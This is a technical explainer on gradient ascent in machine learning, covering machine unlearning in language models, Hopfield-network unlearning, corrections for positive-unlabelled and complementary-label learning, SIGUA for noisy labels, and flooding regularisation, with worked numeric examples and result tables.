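# Gradient ascent as a training signal: raising a loss to regularise a model or make it forget

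## What it means to raise a loss

In machine learning, gradient ascent is an update that changes a model's parameters in the direction that increases a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its training data. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which lowers the loss. Researchers use gradient ascent mainly for regularisation and machine unlearning. Regularisation is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Both uses change a single sign in the gradient descent formula, and how well either works depends mostly on how far the reversed steps raise the loss.

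### Parameters, loss and gradient

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe a small classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It computes six features of a review, such as the number of positive words and the number of negative words, multiplies each by a weight (2.5 for positive words, −5.0 for negative ones), and adds the results and a constant. The six weights and the constant are the parameters. For their sample review the sum is 0.833. This sum is called the logit, usually written z, and it can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns it into the probability that the review is positive, here 0.70. A large language model has billions of parameters instead of seven, but its final step works in much the same way. It computes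 a logit for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for which one comes next.

When there are more than two possible answers, a function called softmax replaces the sigmoid. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses a picture classifier with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the picture shows a chicken, and −ln 0.10, about 2.30, if it shows a dog. It approaches 0 as the correct answer's probability approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

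The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters and ascent adds it:

descent: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

ascent: θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the step size, or learning rate. Whoever trains the model chooses η, which is a small positive number. In code, ascent is often implemented as descent on −L.

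The chicken picture shows what one step does, if for simplicity we treat the three logits as the parameters. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the list of correct values (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), which is 0.21 for the cat, −0.31 for the chicken and 0.10 for the dog. A descent step of size 1 subtracts these values from the logits, which raises the chicken's logit and lowers the other two, and the loss falls from 0.37 to about 0.25. An ascent step of the same size adds them, which lowers the chicken's logit and raises the other two, and the loss rises from 0.37 to about 0.55. The cat's logit rises more than the dog's only because the cat already had a higher probability. The ascent gradient indicates which answer should become less likely, but not what should replace it.

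### Where the reversed step appears

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for work on unlearning. The forget set is the training data that the model should forget, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard for judging unlearning because it was never trained on the forget set, but for a large model it usually takes too much compute to produce. Benchmarks are therefore kept small enough to make a comparison model practical. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned language models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made 1, 5 or 10 per cent of that data the forget set. Its comparison model was fine-tuned only on the remainder.

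Methods that use gradient ascent differ mainly in what, if anything, stops it. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) presents flooding, a regularisation method in which training descends while the loss is above a chosen level b and ascends while it is below. Ascent to a set level is self-limiting because each upward step brings the loss closer to that level, where training switches back to descent.

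Gradient difference raises one part of an objective while it lowers another. The model descends on the retain set and ascends on the forget set, which Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, write as

θ ← θ − α_r∇L_r(θ) + α_f∇L_f(θ)

where L_r and L_f are the losses on the retain and forget sets and α_r and α_f are separate step sizes. This looks like a balance, and it is natural to expect the retain term to act as a brake. It does, but only indirectly. The retain loss cannot fall below zero while the forget loss can rise forever, so L_r − L_f, the quantity that the method minimises when the two step sizes are equal, has no lowest value. Any restraint comes from the fact that both losses depend on the same parameters: if forgetting damages the model broadly enough, the retain loss rises and pushes back. How strong that push is depends on how much the two sets overlap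 in what they require of the model. Garg and colleagues found that weights still grew excessively under gradient difference, and they put this down to the ascent term.

Plain ascent maximises the average loss on the forget set, with no target level for the loss and no opposing term. The only limit is the number of steps chosen. Running it for too long causes catastrophic collapse, the rapid loss of the model's general ability. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse within tens of steps.

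Two other well-known techniques contain an ascent step and are easy to confuse with these. Sharpness-aware minimisation briefly ascends in parameter space to find a nearby point with high loss, then uses the gradient from that point to descend from the original parameters. Adversarial training ascends in the input, looking for the small change to an example that raises the loss most, then descends on the changed example. Both use ascent to search for a worst case, but the update that the model keeps is meant to lower a loss.

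### Why ascent speeds up

For the correct answer's logit, the gradient of cross-entropy is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Its size is therefore 1 − p. (The derivation takes one line. The loss equals the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all the logits, minus the correct answer's logit. The derivative of the first part is p, and the derivative of the second is 1.)

Under descent, p rises towards 1 and the push, of size 1 − p, shrinks towards 0. An example that the model already fits well therefore barely moves the parameters, and training slows down by itself. Ascent on data that the model has learned starts with p near 1, where the push is weak. The push grows as p falls and approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so an answer continues to produce a nearly full-size gradient even after its probability has become negligible.

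The same point follows from the curvature of the loss. Dive into Deep Learning shows that cross-entropy is convex in the logits, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl. Because the logits are unbounded, the loss has no highest point. Zhang and colleagues worked out that, for a simple linear classifier, the gradient of a forgotten example is roughly the input itself. The input is constant, so each further step can shift the model's output by about the same amount as the last, and the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

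Deep networks are not convex in their parameters, so the argument needs more care. Garg and colleagues prove that if ascent sends the loss of an ordinary multilayer network to infinity, the logits also grow without bound. The last layer produces the logits by multiplying its weights with its inputs, so if those inputs stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit; otherwise, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The theorem covers only the eventual behaviour under ascent alone, and real runs stop long before the loss reaches infinity, but it does explain why the trouble shows up as large weights.

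Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two signs directly in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*. They trained some models on the TOFU data with the retain loss minus β times the forget loss (ascent), and others with the retain loss plus β times the forget loss (descent), for a range of values of β. At every value, the model trained with ascent lost more general ability and ended further from the original model, while the one trained with descent stayed stable. This is expected from 1 − p, because the model had already learned the forget set, which left very little gradient for further descent. The comparison isn't quite fair for that reason, but this difference in gradient is itself the asymmetry between ascent and descent.

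### A single logit

The simplest example has one logit z and two possible answers. The correct answer has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the loss is ln(1 + e^−z). Suppose training has brought z to 4, so that p is 0.982 and the loss is 0.018, and ascent then begins with a step size of 1. Each step lowers z by 1 − p, which equals 1/(1 + e^z). In the continuous-time approximation, which replaces each whole step with many tiny ones, z + e^z falls by exactly 1 per whole step. It starts at 4 + e^4, or about 58.6, so after t steps it is about 58.6 − t.

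| Logit z | Probability p | Loss | Push, 1 − p | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 54.9 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 57.6 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 60.5 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 63.6 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 1.000 | 68.6 |

Ascent needs about 58 steps to bring the logit from 4 to 0, where the model is merely undecided. It needs only 11 more to reach −10, where the loss is 10 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. More than half of the first 58 steps go on the stretch from 4 to 3, during which almost nothing visible happens. (Whole steps, which is what a computer would take, add two or so to the count.)

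The table also describes descent if it is read in reverse, since descent takes the same 58 steps to go from 0 to 4. Ascent in this example therefore retraces training, which is the intuition behind using it for unlearning. Descent then slows so much that it needs about 22,000 steps to get from 4 to 10, so the exact stopping point hardly matters. Ascent does not slow down when it passes the point where training began, and the gradient gives no sign that it has done so.

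This makes it hard to choose when to stop. If a retrained model would have put the logit at −1, a probability of 0.27, ascent reaches that value after 59.2 steps. Stopping 10% too early leaves the probability at 0.80, so the model has forgotten rather little. If ascent runs 10% too long, the probability falls to 0.0014, far below what a model trained without the data would produce. That is also a failure, because such a conspicuously low probability is itself a trace of the data.

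The right time to stop also depends heavily on how confident the model was at the start. Reaching 0 takes 22 steps from z = 3 (p = 0.953) and 152 from z = 5 (p = 0.993). Three answers that all look well learned can therefore need stopping times that differ by a factor of seven. If they were in one forget set and moved independently, then when the middle one reached 0, the least confident would have a loss of 34.5 and the most confident a loss of 0.01. In a real network they share parameters, so they do not move independently, and an answer that ascent has already driven far down still contributes a full-strength gradient to those parameters.

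The step counts do not carry over to language models, where most experiments use AdamW. This optimiser rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, which makes it insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The long initial period of little change should therefore be much shorter than in the table, but ascent still has no end point. In practice people stop after a few epochs (passes through the forget set), which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes to the danger of collapse. Zhang and colleagues found the right moment to stop to be "highly instance-dependent", with no pattern they could discern.

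Training could instead stop at a set level of loss, as flooding does, rather than after a set number of steps. That works for one logit, but a whole forget set would need a separate limit for each answer. The three answers above have a mean loss of nearly 12, which is not close to the loss of any of them. *BLADE* (2026) does something similar for language models. Its replacement loss has a gradient of exactly zero at any token where the model's uncertainty has passed a set level. Somebody still has to choose that level. The natural choice would be the retrained model's level on the same answer, but finding it requires the retraining that people use unlearning to avoid.

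## Reversed learning steps before flooding, 1983 to 2020

Researchers were reversing learning steps, and having to decide when to stop, decades before anyone tried to make a language model forget. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, used such a step to improve a small memory network. From 2017, researchers in Tokyo used it to reduce overfitting in classifiers that learn from incomplete or faulty labels. Unlike the 1983 rule, their versions had a measurable sign that the model had gone too far.

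### The 1983 unlearning rule

The network of Hopfield and colleagues, now known as a Hopfield network, has N model neurones, each with the value +1 or −1. A memory is a list of N such values. Every pair of neurones i and j has a connection of strength T_ij, the same in both directions, and storing a set of memories means setting

T_ij = Σ_s μ_i^s μ_j^s

where μ_i^s is the value of neurone i in memory s and the sum runs over all the memories. Each memory adds 1 to the connection between two neurones that have the same value in it, and subtracts 1 if their values differ.

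Recall begins from any starting state. The neurones update one at a time, in random order. Each one adds up the values of the others, weighted by the connections, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. This continues until no update changes anything. If the starting state resembles one memory much more than the others, the network ends in that memory. The reason is a quantity called the energy,

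E(μ) = −Σ_{i≠j} T_ij μ_i μ_j

which falls whenever a neurone changes its value. The network therefore runs downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley, and the storage rule puts valleys at the memories. Deep valleys tend to be wide too, so more starting states lead to them.

That causes two problems. Some memories are much easier to reach than others, and the network also has valleys that match no stored memory, known as spurious memories. Hopfield and colleagues traced one kind to groups of three memories. Suppose the network stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", where white and black are opposite patterns and grey resembles both equally. The connections that tie Walter to white cancel the ones that tie Walter to black, so "Walter, grey" can become stable as well.

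Their remedy was to start the network in a random state, let it settle into some final state f, and change every connection by

ΔT_ij = −ε μ_i^f μ_j^f

where ε is a small positive number. This is the storage rule with its sign reversed and its size reduced. Its effect on the energy of f follows by substitution: each of the N(N − 1) terms in the sum contributes ε, so the energy rises by εN(N − 1). With 32 neurones and ε = 0.01 the rise is 9.92, whereas storing a memory lowers its energy by 992. Other states move much less. The energy of a second state changes by ε(m² − N), where m is the number of neurones on which it agrees with f minus the number on which it disagrees. For unrelated states m² is N on average, so the expected change is zero.

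The rule is also exactly gradient ascent. The derivative of the energy with respect to T_ij is −μ_i μ_j, so storing a memory is one descent step of size 1 on that memory's energy, and unlearning is one ascent step of size ε on the energy of f. The derivative does not depend on the connections, so the step does not shrink as the energy rises. The rule targets whatever state the network happens to settle into, whereas in machine unlearning someone chooses what to forget.

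Hopfield and colleagues tried unlearning on 32 neurones with five memories and ε = 0.01. They measured accessibility, the fraction of random starting states that lead to a given final state. Unlearning reduced the variation in accessibility among the five memories from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.4, and made the spurious memories less accessible in total. Capping the connection strengths or adding a threshold instead did not work as well. They thought the likely explanation was feedback, since random starts end most often in the widest valleys and unlearning therefore weakens those most.

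This feedback evens out the valleys but provides no stopping point. A network with no useful memories left still settles into some state, and the rule still subtracts the same amount. At ε = 0.01, 500 unlearning steps subtract as much in total as storing five memories added. Hopfield and colleagues warned, "Too much unlearning will ultimately destroy the stored memories."

The same issue of *Nature* carried a hypothesis by Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison that dream sleep does something similar in the brain. According to Kinouchi and Kinouchi in *Dreams, Endocannabinoids and Itinerant Dynamics in Neural Networks*, random stimulation during sleep sets off parasitic or over-stable patterns of activity, which a reversed learning rule then weakens. They call the process self-limiting because a weakened pattern comes up less often, whereas a strengthened one would come up more often and be strengthened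 further until it dominated. This limits how much one pattern is weakened relative to the others, but not the total amount of unlearning.

Learning in the Boltzmann machine, a related network of the same period, does have a natural end point. The machine's neurones fluctuate at random, and its learning rule has two phases. The positive phase strengthens each connection by the average product of the two neurones' values while the network receives training data. The negative phase subtracts the same average, measured while the network runs freely, so the network unlearns what it produces by itself. Once the free-running averages match those of the data, the two phases cancel and learning stops.

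*Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies a variant of Hopfield unlearning that resembles a single negative phase. In one step, it subtracts ε times the correlations that the stored connections produce when the neurones fluctuate almost at random. Simulations and an approximate theory both suggest that this suppresses spurious memories and improves recall. Because there is only one step, the user has to choose ε but not when to stop.

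### Unlearning with a limit on connection strength

In *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026) study how the original rule goes wrong and whether capping the strength of the connections prevents it. They stored random patterns in networks of typically 200 neurones, then applied unlearning steps one-hundredth the size of a storage step, the same ratio as in 1983. A memory counted as recalled if the network, started exactly on it, settled into a state that differed from it in at most 2% of the neurones. They report the numbers of stored memories (the load) and recalled memories as fractions of the number of neurones.

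Without a cap, a large Hopfield network recalls none of its memories once its load exceeds about 0.138, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Below that load, unlearning makes no difference to recall at first, but eventually wipes out every memory. Above it, recall starts at zero, climbs as unlearning removes the spurious memories, and then falls back to zero. With the best number of unlearning steps, the network can recall its memories up to a load of about 0.8, nearly six times the usual capacity. That number rises with the load, so no single stopping time suits every network.

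For the capped version, Marinari and colleagues kept every connection between −0.4 and 0.4. One storage step in a network of 200 neurones changes a connection by about 0.07 in their units, so six steps in the same direction reach the cap. Under heavy load, such a network keeps its most recent memories and gradually loses older ones, instead of losing them all at once. Recall begins at about 0.05, and unlearning roughly triples it. At a load of 0.4, their extrapolation to very large networks gives 0.043 before unlearning and 0.139 at the peak. Recall peaks after roughly the same number of steps over a wide range of loads, which makes it easier to stop at the right time. However, the cap reduces capacity, since 0.139 is far below the uncapped network's best.

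Too much unlearning still harms the capped network, whose recall reaches a pronounced peak and then declines. In a further experiment, Marinari and colleagues alternated storage with unlearning at a load of 1.2, this time with unlearning steps one-tenth the size of storage steps. The best cycles had 20 to 40 storage steps and 50 to 120 unlearning steps, so unlearning removed much less than storage added. With too much unlearning per cycle, the capped network lost all its memories, just as the uncapped one did. The cap did widen the margin for error, as the uncapped network, tested at a load of 0.8, performed well only when storage and unlearning were almost exactly in balance. This matters for later work on large models, where growing weights are the visible symptom of ascent gone wrong, because a model can lose what it knew even when a cap keeps every weight small.

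### An estimate that falls below zero

The Tokyo work started from a different problem, positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier has to learn to separate positive from negative examples using only some known positives and a large unlabelled mixture of both. For instance, a search tool might have a list of documents that a user wanted and a pool that nobody has judged. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) found that flexible models overfit badly on this task, and used a reversed step to correct the overfitting.

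The quantity to minimise is the risk, the average loss over all the data that the classifier might meet. If a share π of the data is positive, the risk is

R = π R_p⁺ + (1 − π) R_n⁻

Here R_p⁺ is the average loss on positives when "positive" counts as the right answer, and R_n⁻ is the average loss on negatives when "negative" does. Without any labelled negatives there is no direct way to measure R_n⁻. The unlabelled pool is a mixture in known proportions, however, so the loss from treating the whole pool as negative is

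R_u⁻ = π R_p⁻ + (1 − π) R_n⁻

where R_p⁻ is the loss from treating positives as negatives. Solving this for the last term and putting the result into the first equation gives

R = π R_p⁺ + R_u⁻ − π R_p⁻

The training data are enough to estimate every term on the right. For a fixed classifier, the estimate is correct on average, but it becomes unreliable when a model trains on the same data used to compute it.

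Suppose that half the data are positive and that there are 100 labelled positives. A flexible model can memorise those 100, giving each a logit of 20, and confidently classify everything in the pool as negative. R_p⁺ and R_u⁻ are then close to zero. R_p⁻ is about 20 under the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, so the estimated risk is about −10. Doubling the logits to 40 lowers it to about −20. Yet the classifier is useless, because it rejects every positive it hasn't memorised.

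The minus sign causes this, because lowering −πR_p⁻ means raising R_p⁻. Ordinary descent on this estimate therefore already includes ascent on one of its losses. As with gradient difference, an unbounded loss leaves the objective with no lowest value. A bounded loss limits how far the estimate can fall, but the model can still overfit. Kiryo and colleagues used a loss with a maximum of 1 in their experiments, so the estimate could not fall below −π, but it still became negative and the models overfitted.

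The true value of R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻ cannot be negative, because it equals (1 − π)R_n⁻, an average of losses that are never below zero. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replaced this part of the estimate with zero whenever it fell below zero:

R̃ = π R_p⁺ + max(0, R_u⁻ − π R_p⁻)

The new estimate is slightly too high on average. This bias provably shrinks exponentially as the data grow, as long as the classifier's true loss on negatives stays above some positive minimum.

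For each mini-batch, the small random portion of the data used for one update, their training algorithm computes r = R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻. If r is at least −β, the model takes an ordinary descent step on the whole estimate. If r is lower, it takes a step that raises r, with the step size multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The tolerance β allows for r falling below zero by chance in a small batch. The maximum in the formula would only stop a negative r from affecting the update, whereas the reversed step undoes some of the fit that has already happened. Raising r tends to lower R_p⁻, which makes the scores of the memorised positives less extreme.

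Kiryo and colleagues illustrated this by training a small neural network to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labelled. The network had more than 500 parameters for each of those 150 examples. With the uncorrected estimate, the training risk kept falling and went below zero, while the test risk started below the ordinary classifier's and ended above it. With the correction, the training risk levelled off and the test risk ended lowest of the three. In a separate run with a linear model, the corrected and uncorrected methods gave identical results.

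With larger networks and 1,000 labelled positives, the corrected method also overcame the overfitting on all four data sets that Kiryo and colleagues tried. It beat ordinary training with a limited number of labelled negatives on three of them and matched it on the fourth. The method needs the value of π, which users normally have to estimate. On MNIST, errors in π made the results worse, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other data sets, a value somewhat above the true one sometimes helped, perhaps because a higher value triggers the correction more often.

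These experiments show that the correction as a whole works, but they don't show that the reversed step is needed, because Kiryo and colleagues did not compare it with the simpler option of only setting r to zero. They also ran every experiment with γ = 1, so the discount was never applied.

### Labels that rule out one class

*Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) made the missing comparison on another kind of incomplete data. A complementary label names one class that an example does not belong to, such as "not a 7". These labels are cheaper to collect than ordinary labels because a worker only has to answer yes or no about a randomly chosen class.

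Labels that each rule out one class are enough to estimate the ordinary risk if the ruled-out class is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. With K classes, the estimated loss of an example is the sum of its losses under all K possible answers, minus K − 1 times its loss under the ruled-out answer. For ten digits, the estimate subtracts nine times a loss that can grow without limit. A model that has memorised which digit each label rules out, and considers the other nine equally likely, has a loss of about 2.2 for each of those nine answers. If its loss for the ruled-out digit is 20, the estimate is 9 × 2.2 + 20 − 9 × 20, or about −140. Its real loss on these images is about 2.2, hardly better than the 2.3 it would get by giving all ten digits equal probability.

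The same thing happened in training. A linear model's estimated risk on MNIST became negative around epoch 100, at about the same time as its test accuracy peaked and began to decline slowly. The estimated risk of a network with one hidden layer became negative much sooner, and its accuracy then dropped sharply.

The estimate splits into one part for each true class, and none should be negative, so Ishida and colleagues applied the reversed step class by class. If every part is above −β in a mini-batch, training descends on their sum. If any part is below −β, training ascends on only those parts, so that losses that are already large do not grow further.

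The experiments compared the raw estimate with two modified versions, one that set each negative part to zero and one that used reversed steps. For linear models, all three performed about equally well. For the more flexible networks, the raw estimate did worst, setting negative parts to zero did better, and reversing the step did best for most of the training run. This is direct evidence that raising the loss again has a benefit beyond merely stopping its descent.

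The results were more mixed against earlier methods. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four trials. Forward correction and pairwise comparison are older ways of learning from complementary labels. The column headed "new validation" gives results for forward correction with its settings and stopping point chosen using the new risk estimate.

| Data set | Reversed step | Forward correction | Forward correction, new validation | Pairwise comparison |
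|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 79.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 78.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese script) | 63.8 | 62.0 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 36.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The reversed step had its clearest lead on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four datasets. On MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, forward correction did slightly better once it used the new estimate for validation, so part of the progress came from the estimate rather than the reversed step.

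### Labels that are wrong

*SIGUA* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2020) applied the reversed step to individual examples to deal with noisy labels, meaning that some training labels are wrong. Neural networks learn general patterns first and memorise the mislabelled examples later, so test accuracy rises and then falls. SIGUA, short for stochastic integrated gradient underweighted ascent, sorts each mini-batch into good, bad and uncertain examples. It uses gradient descent on the good ones and gradient ascent on the bad ones, with the bad examples' loss multiplied by a small γ, and ignores the uncertain ones.

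To show why ignoring bad examples isn't enough, Han and colleagues gave 80% of the MNIST training images a wrong label. They trained two networks on the full set for 150 epochs, after which both had memorised it and had a test accuracy of 23%. For the next 150 epochs, they used the true labels to identify the 48,000 mislabelled images. When they left those images out, one network forgot 5% of the wrong labels and the other forgot none, and test accuracy rose to 59% and 41% respectively. When they instead used gradient ascent on those images with γ = 0.001, both networks forgot 99% of the wrong labels and reached a test accuracy of 95%.

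Han and colleagues found that the networks ended up agreeing with the wrong labels less than 1% of the time, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. They conclude that the networks had learned that these labels were false, in effect turning them into complementary labels. But the low rate is not enough to show this, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine other digits, would match a random wrong label only about 0.6% of the time. The difference between forgetting a label and learning that it is false hardly matters for noisy labels, since a wrong answer should have a low probability, but it matters a great deal in machine unlearning, where the answers to be forgotten are usually correct.

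In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, so Han and colleagues tested two ways of guessing. The first ranks the examples in each mini-batch by loss. It treats those with the smallest losses as good and applies the reversed step to the next group. It skips the examples with the largest losses, because the model has not memorised them and so has little to forget. *Pumpout* (2018), an earlier version of the same work, applied gradient ascent to all examples outside the small-loss group.

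The second version of SIGUA uses backward correction, an existing method that adjusts the losses according to how often each class is mistaken for each other class. Like the estimates above, the adjusted losses can go negative. This version takes a reversed step on an example when the sum of its adjusted losses over all classes is negative.

Both versions did well on MNIST, but they were given the true noise rates, which real users would have to estimate. With half the labels wrong at random, the ranking version reached 98.1% and the backward-correction version 97.7%, compared with 99.6% for training on clean labels. When 45% of each digit's labels were changed to the next digit, the ranking version scored 89.4% and the backward-correction version 99.5%. Loss is a poorer guide to which labels are wrong in that case, because each digit's wrong labels are all the same.

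Ascent's contribution is clearest in a test on CIFAR-10, where Han and colleagues replaced 40% of the training images with unrelated pictures of house numbers but kept the old labels. Standard training reached 56.4%. Training only on small-loss examples reached 79.7%, and adding the reversed step brought that to 81.3%. The corresponding figures for backward correction were 52.0%, 73.4% and 74.3%. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the bad examples, and ascent added one or two points. Ascent added 36 and 54 points in the MNIST demonstration, but those gains depended on knowing exactly which labels were wrong and starting from networks that had already memorised them.

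The two versions also needed very different amounts of ascent. Han and colleagues warn that without a reduced weight "training may be completely destroyed", especially with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Their ranking version used a γ of 0.01 or 0.001. Yet the backward-correction version used γ = 1 throughout, including on MNIST with Adam, as did the experiments on positive-unlabelled data and complementary labels. The optimisers and settings differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the rules for triggering ascent could plausibly explain the pattern. A ranking always marks some examples as bad, however far the model has already pushed them, whereas a test for negative values switches the ascent off once the value is back above zero. An ordinary cross-entropy loss never falls below zero, so flooding, the 2020 successor to these corrections, needs a threshold above zero.

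## Flooding: holding the training loss above zero, 2020

Flooding extended gradient ascent to ordinary data with complete labels. In 2020, Ishida and colleagues argued that a training loss near zero is often harmful, and proposed holding it at a small positive value.

### Zero error and zero loss

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. A large network can often bring it to zero because it has enough parameters to memorise the training set. The training loss keeps falling after that because cross-entropy also depends on the model's confidence. A model that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making its logits larger.

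This can raise the loss on new data. Suppose a two-class model gets 90% of new examples right, with a logit of 4 for the correct answer, and 10% wrong, with a logit of −2. Its mean loss on them is 0.23. Doubling every logit changes none of its predictions, but the mean loss rises to 0.40, because the loss on each mistake goes from 2.13 to 4.02. The model is now overconfident and gives its wrong answers a probability of 98%, up from 88%. On a training set that the model classifies perfectly, the same doubling lowers the loss.

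Ishida and colleagues divide overfitting into stages. At first the training and test losses both fall, but the training loss falls faster. Then the test loss starts to rise. In the last stage, which flooding prevents, the training loss gets close to zero. Older regularisers, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), also make a low training loss harder to reach. But their settings do not correspond to any particular loss, and a weak setting may not keep a large network's training loss away from zero.

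### The flooded objective

If J(θ) is the training loss and b is the flood level, flooding minimises

J̃(θ) = |J(θ) − b| + b

When J is above b, the two b's cancel and J̃ equals J, so training proceeds as usual. When J is below b, J̃ equals 2b − J. Its gradient is −∇J, so a descent step on J̃ is an ascent step on J. With b = 0.1, for instance, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and the only way to reduce that number is to raise the original loss. The "+ b" at the end has no effect on the gradient. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the method takes one extra line after the loss calculation:

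`flood = (loss - b).abs() + b`

In the one-logit example, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of 2.25 and a probability of 0.905. Flooding reaches this point by ascending for about 47 steps from a logit of 4, or by descending for about 11 steps from a logit of 0. The gradient there has a size of 0.095 in either direction, so with a step size of 1 the logit keeps oscillating but stays within about 0.1 of 2.25.

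Flooding controls only the average loss across examples. Ten answers have a mean loss of 0.1 if the model gives each a probability of 0.905, but also if nine have a loss near zero and the tenth has a loss of 1, which is a probability of 0.37. If the flood level b is 0.1 and the nine then improve slightly, the mean drops below b and training performs gradient ascent on all ten, including the one the model has not yet learned. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) describes this problem. In *AdaFlood* (2023), Bae, Ahmed and colleagues make the related objection that one constant level treats all examples as equally difficult.

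Ishida and colleagues tried two other ways of keeping the loss up. One replaced the absolute value with a square, (J − b)² + b, so that the gradient shrinks near the flood level. It beat ordinary training on two of three artificial data sets and matched it on the third, but the absolute value did best overall. The other gave the model no gradient whenever the loss was below b, and in preliminary experiments it did no better than ordinary training. That suggests the ascent itself matters, in line with the earlier results on complementary labels, although a remark about preliminary experiments is weak evidence.

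### What happens in mini-batches

In practice, training compares b with the loss of the current mini-batch rather than the loss on the whole training set, which changes the objective. Suppose b is 0.1 and the training set consists of two mini-batches, with losses of 0.02 and 0.18. Their average is 0.1, so the full-batch flooded loss is already at its minimum of 0.1. Mini-batch training still ascends on the first and descends on the second. Each has a flooded loss of 0.18, so the average flooded loss is also 0.18.

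The general rule, for M mini-batches of equal size with losses J_1 to J_M, is

|J − b| + b ≤ (1/M) Σ_m (|J_m − b| + b)

The full-batch objective averages the losses before taking the absolute difference from b, so differences above and below b cancel. The mini-batch version takes the absolute differences first, which prevents this. By Jensen's inequality for convex functions, it therefore minimises an upper bound on the full-batch objective, and the two are equal only when no two mini-batch losses lie on opposite sides of b. In effect, it pushes every mini-batch's loss towards b.

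In *iFlood*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that the gap between the two objectives widens as mini-batches get smaller, because the average loss of a few examples varies more. Ishida and colleagues compared mini-batch sizes of 1, 10 and 50 on artificial data and found that smaller mini-batches did not generally do worse. But with a single example per mini-batch, which applies the flood level to each example separately, flooding helped on only one of their three data sets.

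### Experiments with wrong labels

The first experiments used artificial data so that Ishida and colleagues could control how many labels were wrong. One data set was two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions. The other two were in a plane, one with a wavy boundary between the classes and the other with the classes arranged in interlocking spirals. The spirals had 100 training points per class, and the other two data sets had only 100 each in total. The model was a network with five hidden layers of 500 units, far more than such a small data set needs, and it was trained for 500 epochs.

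Ishida and colleagues flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels at random in both the training and the test data. They tried flood levels from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, where 0 is ordinary training, and chose the one with the best accuracy on separate validation data. They also ran each method with early stopping, which uses the model from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and the chosen level without early stopping, averaged over ten trials.

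| Data | Wrong labels | Ordinary | Ordinary, early stopping | Flooding | Flooding, early stopping | Chosen b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds | 1% | 90.5 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 0.17 |
| Two clouds | 5% | 84.8 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 0.22 |
| Two clouds | 10% | 78.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 0.32 |
| Spirals | 1% | 97.7 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 0.03 |
| Spirals | 5% | 89.9 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 0.12 |
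| Spirals | 10% | 82.4 | 84.5 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 0.24 |
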